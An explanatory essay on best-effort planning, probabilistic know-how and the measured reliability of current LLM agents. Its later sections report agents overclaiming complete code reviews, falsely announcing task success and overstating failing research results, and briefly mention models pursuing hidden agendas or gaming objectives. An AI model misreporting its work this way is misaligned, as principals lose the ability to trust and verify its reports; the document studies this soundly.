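When no plan is certain to work, some strategies are still better than others. Benjamin Aminof, Giuseppe De Giacomo and Sasha Rubin proposed a standard for such cases in 2021. One strategy *dominates* another if it achieves the goal against every behaviour of the environment that the other can cope with, and against at least one more. A strategy is *best-effort* if no other strategy dominates it. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) describes an agent with such a strategy as one that does nothing to prevent its own success needlessly. (LTLf is a logic for stating goals about finite sequences of events.)

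A robot courier has to deliver a parcel to an office. It cannot open the front door itself, and somebody inside may or may not answer the bell. Once inside, it can always reach the office. Ringing, going in if the door opens and delivering the parcel is a best-effort strategy. Leaving without ringing is not, because it fails even when somebody would have answered. Ringing, going in and then staying in the lobby is not one either, because the courier can guarantee delivery once the door opens. As *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025) points out, a best-effort strategy guarantees that the goal is reached once the environment's cooperation has made that possible.

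A best-effort strategy always exists. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023) proves this by improving an arbitrary strategy step by step. Each step finds a sequence of events after which the agent could do better, and replaces the rest of the strategy from there with the best available continuation. The limit of these improvements is a best-effort strategy. If the agent has a *winning* strategy, one that achieves the goal whatever the environment does, the best-effort strategies are exactly the winning ones, so a designer who asks for best effort still gets the guarantee.

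Marco Faella had studied a similar idea for games. His *Best-Effort Strategies for Losing States* (2008) argues that a player who cannot force a win should still play rationally, since they may win anyway, even against a competitive opponent. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) describes Faella's method for certain kinds of goal. The player uses a winning strategy from every position that has one, and otherwise follows a route that would succeed if the opponent cooperated.

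Best effort falls short because it ignores how likely each behaviour of the environment is. Suppose the building also has a back door and the courier has time to ring at only one door. Somebody answers the front door 99% of the time and the back door 1% of the time. On some days only the back door might be answered, so going to the front does not dominate going to the back, and both strategies are best-effort. *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (2024) sets out a stricter standard, the *dominant* strategy, which does at least as well as every alternative against every behaviour of the environment. The courier has no dominant strategy and needs probabilities to prefer the front door.

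### Know-how with a threshold

*How Lucky Are You to Know Your Way?* (Castro, D'Argenio and Fervari, 2025) extends Wang's logic of knowing how by adding a minimum probability of success, q, to its formula, which becomes Kh_q(ψ, φ). In the simplest version, the formula is true if one fixed sequence of actions reaches φ with probability at least q from every state in which ψ holds.

Their example is a person who has to leave a burning building and raise the alarm. A ramp leads, with equal probability, to a place with a panic button or to one where only a mobile phone is usable. The button always works, but the phone call fails 10% of the time. The plan "ramp, then panic button" succeeds half the time. A person who takes the ramp and then uses whichever device is available succeeds with probability

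0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.95.

Whether this person knows how to escape and raise the alarm with a probability of at least 0.9 therefore depends on whether the plan may adapt to events. Castro and colleagues define one version of the logic for fixed plans and another for adaptive ones. Checking such claims about know-how is undecidable for fixed plans, so no algorithm gives the right answer for every model. For adaptive plans, an algorithm can check them in polynomial time if a finite automaton describes each set of plans that the agent treats as equivalent.

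Being able to adapt helps only if the agent chooses well. In another of their models, the first action leads to one of two states with equal probability. The agent then has two possible second actions, and a different one is better in each state. The better action works 90% of the time and the other works 10% of the time. An agent that commits to either second action in advance succeeds half the time. An agent that chooses after seeing the state, but always picks the worse action, succeeds 10% of the time. The adaptive logic assumes this worst case because it treats the agent as having no criterion for choosing between plans that look equally good to it.

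Castro and colleagues also assume the worst about anything to which they assign no probability. The building has two lifts. One fails 20% of the time and the other always fails, but the plan "take the lift" doesn't specify which one the person uses. In the worst case the person takes the one that always fails, so the guaranteed probability of success is zero. In a model with no probabilities at all, a fixed plan meets a threshold above zero only if it is certain to work, as in Wang's original logic. So a threshold makes it easier to attribute know-how only where the designer can supply probabilities.

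Other agents can reduce the probability of success that an agent can guarantee to zero. In *Strategic Coalitions in Stochastic Games*, Naumov and Ros (2019) describe a self-driving car that is overtaking another car when a truck appears ahead. If the self-driving car accelerates, its chance of passing safely is 90% if the other car slows down, 60% if the other car keeps its speed and zero if the other car also accelerates. The self-driving car alone can't guarantee any positive chance of passing safely, but the two cars together can guarantee a 90% chance.

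A threshold can also apply to the agent's information instead of its chance of success. Naumov and Tao (2020), in *Knowing-How under Uncertainty (Extended Abstract)*, attach to know-how the precision with which an agent can measure its situation. In their example, a car approaches a junction at 55 miles per hour, and a self-driving truck can avoid the car by accelerating if the car's speed is at most 58, or by braking if it is at least 56. With a radar accurate to within 2 miles per hour, the truck knows that the speed is between 53 and 57, so accelerating will work. The same is true for any error up to 3. With an error of up to 6, the speed could be anywhere from 49 to 61, and neither action is safe throughout that range. For a physical system, an error margin may be easier to establish than a probability, and success is certain within that margin.

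### What happens over many steps?

A task can have a low chance of success even when each step has a high one. If all n steps have to work, and each works with probability p independently of the others, the chance of completing the task is pⁿ.

| Chance that each step works | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | Practically zero |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
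| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

At 99% per step, the agent is more likely to fail than to succeed once the task has 69 steps.

These figures assume that the steps fail independently. Suppose a designer knows only that each of a hundred steps works 99% of the time. If the failures always occur together, for instance because the network is down one day in a hundred, the whole task succeeds 99% of the time. If no two failures ever occur on the same run, every run could contain exactly one, and the task would never succeed. Independent failures give the 37% figure, which lies between these extremes.

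Retrying makes success more likely. A step that works with probability p succeeds within k independent tries with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. For a step that works 90% of the time, three tries give 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%. A hundred such steps, with up to three tries each, all succeed about 90% of the time, and the agent needs only about 111 tries on average.

The calculation assumes that the agent notices each failure, that a failure does no lasting harm, and that earlier failures don't affect a new try's chance of working. The next table shows what happens to the same task if one of these assumptions is false.

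| Up to three tries at 90% each | One step | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| All three assumptions hold | 99.9% | 90% |
| The agent notices only 80% of its failures | 97.8% | 11% |
| One failure in ten makes the step impossible | 98.8% | 31% |
| If the first try fails, the others fail too | 90% | 0.003% |

A safe that locks permanently after one wrong combination does not allow a second try, and a second try at a cash machine with jammed rollers will fail for the same reason as the first. Unlimited tries would help little when a failure can do lasting harm. In the third row, they would raise the chance of success for one step only from 98.8% to 98.9%.

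An agent can also go wrong by retrying after a success it did not notice, like the robot without a camera at the automatic door. A designer may therefore gain more from a reliable check after each step than from a slightly better first try.

### Does know-how for each step add up?

In Wang's logic, an agent that knows how to complete each of two successive stages also knows how to complete both in sequence. This principle fails if know-how means succeeding with at least a fixed probability, such as 90%. If each stage works 90% of the time, the agent meets the threshold for each stage but completes both only 81% of the time. Unless it has a better route, it does not know how to complete the pair at that threshold. To complete both 90% of the time, it would need each stage to work about 94.9% of the time.

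A weaker rule still holds when no action is certain to work. If the agent can reach r with probability at least s, and can reach q with probability at least t from every state in which r holds, then it can reach q with probability at least s × t. The rule doesn't require the two stages to be independent, because the second guarantee applies in whichever r-state the agent reaches.

The words "from every state" are easy to overlook when somebody tests the stages separately. The swimmer in the earlier example can land at either end of an island, with rapids beyond the southern end. In tests, she reaches the island 90% of the time, and swimmers who set off from the northern end reach the far bank 90% of the time. If the current always carries her to the southern end, her chance of crossing is zero. Multiplying the two rates gives 81%, which is wrong here because the second test covered only the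 northern end.

Naumov and Ros have a more generous rule for agents that act at the same time. In their logic, an agent or group achieves its goal in every outcome that is not a failure, and the probability is only the chance of avoiding failure. Suppose one group can ensure φ with at least an 80% chance of avoiding failure, and a separate group can ensure "if φ, then ψ" with at least a 90% chance. Together they can ensure ψ with at least a 90% chance of avoiding failure, the higher of the two figures. The stronger guarantee still applies when the groups act together because both guarantees concern the same single event and hold whatever anyone else does, whereas each stage of a sequence brings a new chance of failure.

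### The success theorem without certainty

The success theorem can keep its form if the count of remaining actions from the previous section also carries a probability. Let V_n be the best chance of achieving p in at most n more actions. Assume that the agent knows the relevant probabilities and sees the result of each action. Then:

- If the agent already knows that p holds, V_n = 1.
- If it does not and no actions remain, V_0 = 0.
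- Otherwise, V_n is the highest value, among the available actions, of the average of V_(n−1) over that action's possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

Under the modified sure-action rule, the agent always performs an action with this highest average. It follows by induction on n that an agent following the rule achieves p within n actions with probability V_n. If a button turns on a lamp 90% of the time, then V_1 = 0.9, V_2 = 0.99 and V_3 = 0.999. With three actions left, waiting would lower the chance of success from 0.999 to 0.99, so an agent following the rule presses at once.

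The designer has to set the probability threshold for the whole task rather than for each action. If each action must keep the agent on course with a probability of at least q, the guaranteed probability of success over n actions is only qⁿ, or about 37% for a hundred steps at 99%.

This conclusion is weaker than Singh's theorem, which states that the outcome occurs on the real scenario. With a threshold of 95%, an agent that has the intention and the know-how and acts on both can still fail, because the real scenario may be among the other 5%. A failure therefore does not necessarily show that some condition was missing, as it would in Singh's theory. An agent that exactly meets the 95% threshold on each of 20 independent tasks has a 64% chance of failing at least once.

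The agent's behaviour may be uncertain too. If its method fails at most 5% of the time and it abandons its strategy at most 2% of the time, it succeeds at least 93% of the time, whether or not the two problems tend to occur together.

An agent can also meet a threshold for success without being equally confident every time it acts. *Probably Approximately Knowing* (2020) studies requirements of the form "when the agent acts, a certain condition holds with probability at least p". In one example, Alice satisfies such a requirement although, with a probability of 0.9%, she fires while her confidence is below the threshold. Only the agent's average confidence when it acts has to reach the threshold, provided that its confidence reflects the true probabilities given its information. This still limits how often it can act on a weak belief. If the requirement is 99%, the agent must be at least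 90% confident on at least 90% of the occasions when it acts. Otherwise, its average confidence would be below 99% even if it were completely certain the rest of the time.

Probabilities do not remove the qualification problem. A record of how often a car gets its driver to work covers particular roads and weather, so the success rate it gives applies only to similar conditions. The designer no longer has to list everything that could stop the car, but still has to judge whether tomorrow's journey is like the recorded ones.

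## Do current AI agents achieve what they set out to do?

When no action is certain to work, a designer has to rely on records of past success. Researchers now collect such records for agents built on language models. These agents are programs that give a task to a model such as GPT-5 or Claude, carry out the action the model chooses (such as running a command or editing a file), return the result to the model and repeat. Most of the evidence comes from *benchmarks*, fixed sets of tasks with an agreed way of checking success. In 2025 and 2026, the best agents could complete many tasks that take a skilled person hours. They were much worse at completing them every time, and at judging whether they would succeed or had succeeded.

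In nearly all of this research, someone assigns the agent a task and checks the result. Unlike the causal tests described earlier, this does not establish what the agent intends in any formal sense. An agent that fails may have lacked the know-how or may have been pursuing a different outcome. The evidence therefore mainly concerns the success theorem's other conditions: know-how, acting on it, and persistence.

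### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Researchers who test agents call two of the probabilities calculated earlier *pass@k* and *pass^k*, and the two can differ greatly. If an agent makes k independent attempts at a task and each succeeds with probability p, *pass@k* is the chance that at least one succeeds, 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, and *pass^k* is the chance that all of them do, pᵏ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 8 (pass@8) | Success in all 8 (pass^8) |
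|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 80% | Over 99.99% | 17% |
| 95% | Practically 100% | 66% |
| 99% | Practically 100% | 92% |

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test eight candidate fixes and keep one that works. If an agent issues refunds to eight customers, every attempt has to succeed, so pass^k is the better measure. It is also closer to know-how, because an agent that knows how to achieve an outcome in Singh's sense would never fail when it acts on that knowledge.

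Researchers have to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the usual estimate is the number of ways to choose k successful runs divided by the number of ways to choose any k runs. *AgentWorld* (2026), which presents a framework for testing agents in simulations, applies this to an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. There are 45 ways to choose eight of the ten runs, and only one avoids both failures, so the estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%.

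The paper presents this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience, which takes the estimate too literally. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would satisfy eight users in a row 17% of the time. The formula gives the right answer on average over many sets of ten runs, but the estimate from any single set is crude. It is 100% after ten successes, 20% after nine, 2.2% after eight and zero after seven or fewer.

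An average success rate also doesn't show how successes are distributed across tasks. One agent might solve half the tasks in a benchmark every time and the other half never, while another solves every task half the time. Both average 50%, but the chance of solving a randomly chosen task on all eight attempts (pass^8) is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second. GPT-5 falls in between, according to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Of the tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded on every run for about a third, failed on every run for another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

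Someone who wants to delegate one such task needs to know which third it belongs to, and the average does not help with that.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of variation across 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They ran each model five times on every task in two benchmarks. One, GAIA, has 165 general-assistant tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files. The other, τ-bench, simulates customer service, including refunds and booking changes. The researchers used only 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the rest.

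For each task, they converted the success rate p into an *outcome consistency* score of (2p − 1)² and then averaged the scores. A task with four successes in five runs scores 0.36. A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy figures. It also slightly overstates the consistency of erratic agents. With only five runs per task, an agent that succeeds at random half the time would average 0.2, not 0.

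Consistency was low for every model, and agents that could solve a task often failed to solve it again. The researchers found this even after setting the models' *temperature*, which controls random variation in output, to zero wherever the provider allowed it. Accuracy rose substantially over the 24 months of releases, but overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models have more ways of solving a task and so vary more from run to run.

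Rabanser and colleagues also reworded the instructions without changing their meaning. Many models did worse as a result, although most coped well with simulated faults in their tools. An agent has what Singh called reliable know-how only if it has it at every moment in the model, so an agent that can cancel a subscription only when the customer uses the right words does not have it. The study tested only one agent program per benchmark, and a better-designed program might give different results.

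### How much harder is 80% than 50%?

METR measures an agent's ability as a *time horizon*. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, runs the agent six times on each task, and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. A two-hour horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the task, not how long the agent works. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

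The 80% figure for GPT-5 in the table comes from tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, a forum post that relays METR's results.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | About 4 h 49 min | 27 min |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 h | About 3 h |

The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 are from METR's original task suite. METR (2026) later re-estimated 14 models on a larger suite, and most of the new values were within the earlier margins of error. For Mythos Preview, METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because the suite has too few long tasks. Naam puts Mythos Preview's 80% horizon at 4 hours in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*.

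From GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5, the length of tasks the model could complete with 50% reliability more than doubled, while the length it could complete with 80% reliability hardly changed. An engineer who looked only at the 50% figure would expect a much larger improvement on tasks that have to succeed than the 80% figure supports.

Part of the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons may be an artefact of measurement. METR's 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.5's 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR (2026) explained in a March note on its modelling assumptions that errors in the human task times would tend to make 80% horizons too short and the best models' 50% horizons too long. Using one method, METR estimated that correcting for this would cut the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, but it could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. Even after a 60% cut,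 Opus 4.5's 50% horizon would be nearly two hours, about four times its published 80% horizon.

The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI systems. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that each doubling of human time makes a task harder by the same amount. Tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI systems as tasks that take 30 minutes, while difficulty rose steadily outside that range. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This also suggests that a small change in an agent's success rate could greatly change horizons of 25 or 27 minutes.

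METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short. Extending the curve for Claude Opus 4.5 to 99% gives a task length of about seven seconds. This figure is extrapolated rather than measured, and a few broken tasks could change it greatly. Still, it illustrates that a 50% horizon of several hours implies little about the length of task a model can complete almost every time.

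The newest measurements are in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which relays a report by *MIT Technology Review*, describes continued exponential growth in some capabilities and weaker results on tasks that call for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A computer can check the results of most benchmark tasks, and it is unclear how far success on them carries over to tasks whose results a computer can't check.

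### Success rates on real work

Records from inside companies avoid some of these problems because they cover tasks that employees wanted done. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how the company's coding agents perform on its own research. According to a Russian news summary, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the share of tasks that agents completed unaided rose between March 2026 and the November report. It went from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person 2 to 4 hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks that would take 4 to 8 hours.

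Success varied widely with the type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring model training and 72% at answering technical questions. They succeeded only 29% of the time at building environments for training and evaluating models, and 25% at writing code for the systems that run them. OpenAI warns that employees may have changed which tasks they delegate as the agents improved, so the rise in success over time may not be due only to better models.

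Naam, a commentator, used such data to estimate the length of task at which agents succeed 80% of the time. His estimates were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, and about 9 minutes at Google. He calculates that horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. Some of that difference is expected, because METR times people who are new to a project, and Naam notes that an expert in the field may be up to ten times faster. His benchmark figures are also estimates, based on a general index of model capability.

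We can be more confident that current agents fall short than about how far they fall short. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports tests of six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even the two that scored highest on its capabilities index.

### Can agents predict their own success?

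An agent that expects to succeed and then fails lacked the knowledge that know-how requires. Researchers test for this knowledge by asking agents how likely they are to succeed and comparing their answers with the actual results.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents to estimate the chance of success before, during and after a task. All their results showed overconfidence, and some agents that succeeded 22% of the time predicted a success rate of 77%. Estimates made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews made afterwards, even though the agent had strictly less information beforehand, but the differences were not always significant. The most accurate estimates came from prompts that asked the agent to look for bugs in the work.

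Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, also found every model they tested overconfident, though most could tell likely successes from likely failures better than chance. On tasks with many steps, several leading models grew more overconfident as they went along. After experiencing failures, some models lowered their estimates of their chances of success and made much better decisions, but others did not.

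The most useful result for the success theorem is that each model's decisions were approximately rational given what it believed about its chances. It chose badly because it overestimated those chances. Such an agent comes close to obeying Singh's sure-action rule, which requires an agent to perform an action it knows will work if it has one. It fails the know-how premise because it only believes that the action will work, and making it act more faithfully on its beliefs would not help.

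Rabanser and colleagues asked agents to rate their confidence after each task. They measured *calibration*, how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its success rate, and *discrimination*, whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. Calibration was noticeably better in more recent models, especially Claude models. Discrimination had generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models were worse than their predecessors.

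An agent that succeeds on 80% of tasks and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated but has poor discrimination, because it states the same confidence on the tasks it completes and the tasks it fails. A user can learn from the stated confidence how often the agent fails, but can't use it to decide which tasks to check.

Overconfidence can also affect persistence. *ResearchGym* (2026), which tests agents on real AI research problems, describes an agent trying to improve a method for learning from stored experience. It predicted that its scores "should improve substantially", but they stayed near zero. Much later, it described its work as in a "strong state" when its average score was about 17, compared with 3,395 for the method it was meant to beat. The agent made each prediction after changing the code or launching a new job, without testing whether the change had worked.

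This is one transcript, but the researchers saw milder versions in many runs. Agents tended to blame poor results on the settings or the length of training and seldom questioned the approach. An agent that lacks know-how and keeps to its strategy, as Singh's persistence rule requires, wastes time on a method that doesn't work.

### Do agents act on what they know?

An agent can work out the right action and then do something else. Researchers call this the *knowing-doing gap*, and it is directly relevant to the sure-action rule.

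*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied et al., 2025) measured the gap with a *bandit* task, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options, called arms, and has to discover their average rewards. A standard rule scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus for having been tried less often, then picks the arm with the highest score. The model writes out these calculations before it chooses.

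The researchers counted the model as knowing what to do if its written calculation gave the correct arm the highest score. They then classified its choice as optimal if it took that arm, greedy if it took the highest-scoring arm among those it had already tried, and other if it did neither. Comparing the written calculation with the choice shows whether a mistake arose in the reasoning or after it.

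*PaperGuide* (2026), a study that trains a small model to read research papers, repeated the test with three arms, 64 environments and 50 decisions in each. The original model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, reasoned correctly in only 13.7% of decisions, and in those cases it chose the right arm 41.6% of the time. After training, the figures were 16.5% and 50.3%. An agent choosing at random would pick the right arm a third of the time, so the untrained model's correct reasoning barely influenced its choice. Both models are small by current standards, so the result can't be assumed to hold for the leading ones.

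Longer tasks make it harder to separate mistakes of understanding from mistakes of action. An agent running a shop may lose money because it never noticed that demand had shifted, or because it noticed but still acted wrongly. Comparing it with an ideal player who can see the true demand gives a shortfall that includes both kinds of mistake. *STOCKTAKE* (2026) therefore uses a reference player that has only the agent's information and draws the best conclusions from it. An agent that matches this player scores 1, and one that does no better than a simple policy that ignores signs of change scores 0. *STOCKTAKE* separately uses the agent's written reasons to measure how late it detects a change and how often it acts on a correct diagnosis.

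When a model writes the right answer and then does something else, it is debatable whether it really knew the answer when it acted. If it did not, it lacked know-how and broke no rule. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) offers some evidence that suggests the model has the information but fails to use it. Its researchers could still read the relevant hidden fact from the model's internal activity in the layers where the action forms. They found the same failure when the model had already stated its estimate. They describe the analysis by layers as a first step.

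### Do agents know when they have finished?

Know-how in Singh's sense also requires the agent to recognise success. An agent that wrongly concludes it has finished will stop too early and will not retry a step that failed.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested this on jobs that the agents could certainly have done. They gave 12 models five reviewing jobs, such as auditing the security of a billing service or checking a set of mathematical proofs. All the files in a job fitted into the model's working memory at once. The researchers asked each agent what its review had covered, then compared the answer with the record of which files it had opened. A file counted as read if the agent had seen even one line that appeared nowhere else.

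| Result | Runs | Share of 1,140 |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw part of every file | 366 | 32.1% |
| It missed files and admitted it | 152 | 13.3% |
| It missed files and did not mention it | 213 | 18.7% |
| It missed files and claimed a complete review | 409 | 35.9% |

More than two thirds of the runs were incomplete, and in 80.4% of those the final report was misleading. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. When Claude Opus 5 failed to disclose a gap, it always claimed the review was complete, whereas Grok-4.6 usually just didn't mention the gap. In a separate experiment, agents covered more files when they were required to share the work with helper agents, but most reports on reviews that were still incomplete remained misleading.

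The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had seen every file, so leaving files unread made the reviews worse. The results show that an agent can misreport its actions even when the record of them is available to it. They do not show that the agents were trying to deceive anyone, and the definition of overclaiming deliberately leaves out intent. A language model judged whether each report was misleading, but the count of files read did not depend on that judgement.

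Other studies check the outcome of a task rather than the agent's work on it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out errands in simulated personal apps and a database records what changed. Among agent designs that explicitly signal completion, agents falsely claimed success in 75.8% of failures. The rate ranged from 13% to 89% depending on the model. It was higher on easier tasks, where agents claimed to have finished after very little exploration.

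Language models used as judges often missed these failures because they treated a confident closing message, or a long and complicated series of actions, as evidence of success. Asking a second model is therefore less reliable than checking the database. Simple statistical classifiers detected false success reliably within each benchmark.

Agents can also reach a goal without ever reporting it. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) studied this problem, along with false reports of success, in agents that act in a simulated physical environment and must report when they have reached their goal. Across ten models with 1,000 episodes each, correct reports came on average 0.9 to 1.9 steps after the agent first reached the goal. Agents issued 65% to 88% of false reports before making any progress. Models that tended to report too early had similar overall scores to models that tended not to recognise success,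 at around 17% to 25%, so a designer could not tell from the score alone which problem to fix.

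## What should be required of an agent before it is given a goal?

If an agent overestimates its chances and overstates its results, someone else needs to check whether it is fit for a task. The *principal*, the person or organisation handing over a goal, can first check whether the agent meets the conditions of the success theorem: it intends the outcome, knows how to achieve it, acts on what it knows and keeps to its strategy while the strategy works. Designers have to turn each condition into something they can build or test, and the conditions don't cover whether the agent has the right goal.

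### Separating what an agent intends from what it can do

Suppose a customer asks a cash machine for 150 dollars and gets nothing. The opening chapter, *Multiagent Systems*, lists several things people might say about the machine that point to different faults.

| Why the machine does not pay | What is missing | A useful response |
|---|---|---|
| The account holds only 80 dollars, and the machine does not want to exceed the balance | Intention | State the balance |
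| The machine cannot pay out more than 100 dollars | Ability | Offer 100 dollars |
| The machine does not know how to approve an overdraft | Know-how | Refer the customer to the bank's staff |

Singh gives the example of offering a smaller sum, and the other two responses follow the same pattern. The machine should make an offer and wait for an answer. A customer who needs exactly 150 dollars for a deposit may have no use for 100, so a machine that paid out 100 without asking would replace the customer's goal with one of its own.

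The separation also lets a designer require an agent to intend something even when nobody can guarantee success. Singh's example is a rule that agents must intend to keep their promises. An agent breaks this rule if it never tries to keep a promise, but not if it tries and fails.

### When has an agent carried out an instruction?

The philosopher Charles Hamblin distinguished *extensional* satisfaction of an instruction, which allows accidental success, from *whole-hearted* satisfaction, which does not. In *Communications*, the sixth chapter of his book, Singh uses intention and know-how to define the whole-hearted kind. An agent satisfies an instruction to achieve p if p occurs at some later moment and, at every moment until then, the agent intends p and knows how to achieve it:

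(I p ∧ Kh p) U p

I p means that the agent intends p, and U means "until".

With this definition, a designer can turn an instruction into physical requirements. Singh's robot assistant must climb the stairs when its owner calls, so its battery needs enough charge for the climb. Suppose the climb takes 20% of a full charge and the robot's other work uses at most 60% an hour. Ignoring charging time, a full recharge every hour keeps the charge at 40% or more, which is enough. If the other work can use 90% an hour, the charge may be down to 10% when the owner calls, which is too little, so the robot would have to recharge at least every 53 minutes.

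This calculation assumes that the owner wants the robot upstairs soon. Singh's definition of know-how has no deadline, so a robot that can go to its charger first still counts as knowing how to get upstairs. The designer should therefore include the time limit in the outcome, for example "the robot is upstairs within five minutes".

The definition excludes some lucky successes and allows others. When a visitor carries the robot upstairs, the robot has satisfied the call if it was ready and able to climb, but not if its battery was flat, because it then lacked the know-how. Singh deliberately does not require the outcome to result from the agent's own actions, since that would raise the difficult question of when an agent has done something. The choice suits a designer who is looking for faults, because a flat battery will cause trouble on the next call, when there may be no visitor.

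Singh calls a scenario correct if the agents satisfy every message sent in it, and the designer must ensure that only correct scenarios happen. The designer can give agents more know-how, or allow an instruction only after the receiver has promised to obey it, which Singh calls *prior commitment*. In his example, a customer requests a loan only from a bank that has already approved a line of credit. A promise is easier to enforce than an instruction because keeping it depends on the intentions and know-how of the agent that made it.

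In the *contract net*, a protocol that Randall Davis and Reid Smith described in 1983, a manager announces a task, and agents that are able and willing to do it send bids. The manager assigns the task to one bidder, which later reports the result. Singh treats a bid as a conditional promise ("if you give me the task, I will send you the result"), the assignment as an instruction, and the report as a statement that must be true. He can then show that the protocol works if at least one agent bids, the manager accepts at least one bid, and the agents choose and evaluate bids correctly. Current AI agents may not meet the last condition, since an overconfident agent will bid for tasks it cannot do.

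Singh also suggests rules for the principal, though he does not claim they suit every system. The principal should intend the outcome it asks for. It should not tell one agent to raise a voltage while telling another to prevent this. It also should not ask for something that would defeat its own plans, such as raising one voltage when this necessarily raises another that it wants to lower.

### What should the agent do while it works?

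An agent needs to recognise success so that it neither stops early nor undoes its own work. The principal needs to recognise it too, and cannot rely on the agent's report. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, therefore allows a task to be delegated only if its outcome can be verified precisely. If a task is too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the principal divides it until each part can be checked, for example by an automated test or a formal proof. The proposal's term for this is *contract-first decomposition*.

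The rule works well for a program that must pass a set of tests, but badly for a request to design a compelling logo, one of their own examples of a subjective task, because a person still has to judge the result. Checking the parts can also miss a fault in the whole. The swimmer who lands at the southern end of the island has completed the step "reach the island" but cannot get any further.

The agent should keep to its plan while the plan works, but the principal must be able to cancel the request. *ECASL* (Khan and Lespérance, 2005) gives formal rules for adopting and dropping a requested goal. After a request, the agent adopts the goal unless it already has a conflicting one or is unwilling to serve that requester in that matter. If the requester cancels, the agent's goals become what they would have been had the request never been made, with any later requests still in effect. For example,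 if an owner asks a robot to deliver a parcel, then asks it to fetch a newspaper, and then cancels the delivery, the robot stops looking for the address but still fetches the newspaper.

Singh's sure-action rule does not apply to an agent that has no sure action. The principal should require such an agent to report that it has none and, if waiting is safe, to wait for a reply. Few real actions are certain to work, so an agent that followed this requirement literally would report before almost everything it did, and a probability threshold for the whole task is more practical. Suppose the principal requires a 95% chance of success, and the agent has two independent tries that each work 90% of the time. Its chance of success is 99%, so it may start. If the first try fails, its chance falls to 90% and it must report before using the second.

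The principal should base this calculation on measured success rates for similar tasks where they exist, because the agent's own confidence is a poor guide. The right response to the report depends on how much harm another failure could do. Tomašev and colleagues would let a system reassign a failed task automatically if its effects are reversible. If the task is irreversible and critical, they would require the system to stop at once or refer the matter to a person.

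### Whose goal does the success theorem secure?

Suppose an agent meets all these requirements and intends the heater to be on, but its principal wants the room to be warm. The success theorem then implies that the heater will be on. If a window is open, the room can stay cold even though every premise of the theorem holds, because the theorem covers only the outcome the agent intends. Improving the agent's know-how or persistence would make it more certain that the heater is on, but would not make the room warm.

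Someone who acts for another may have different motives or information, a difficulty economists call the *principal-agent problem*. Tomašev and colleagues argue that most present AI agents probably have no hidden agenda, though they cite experiments in which models pursued one. An agent with no hidden agenda can still go wrong if its designers gave it an incomplete objective, or if it found a way to score well on the stated objective that defeats the purpose.

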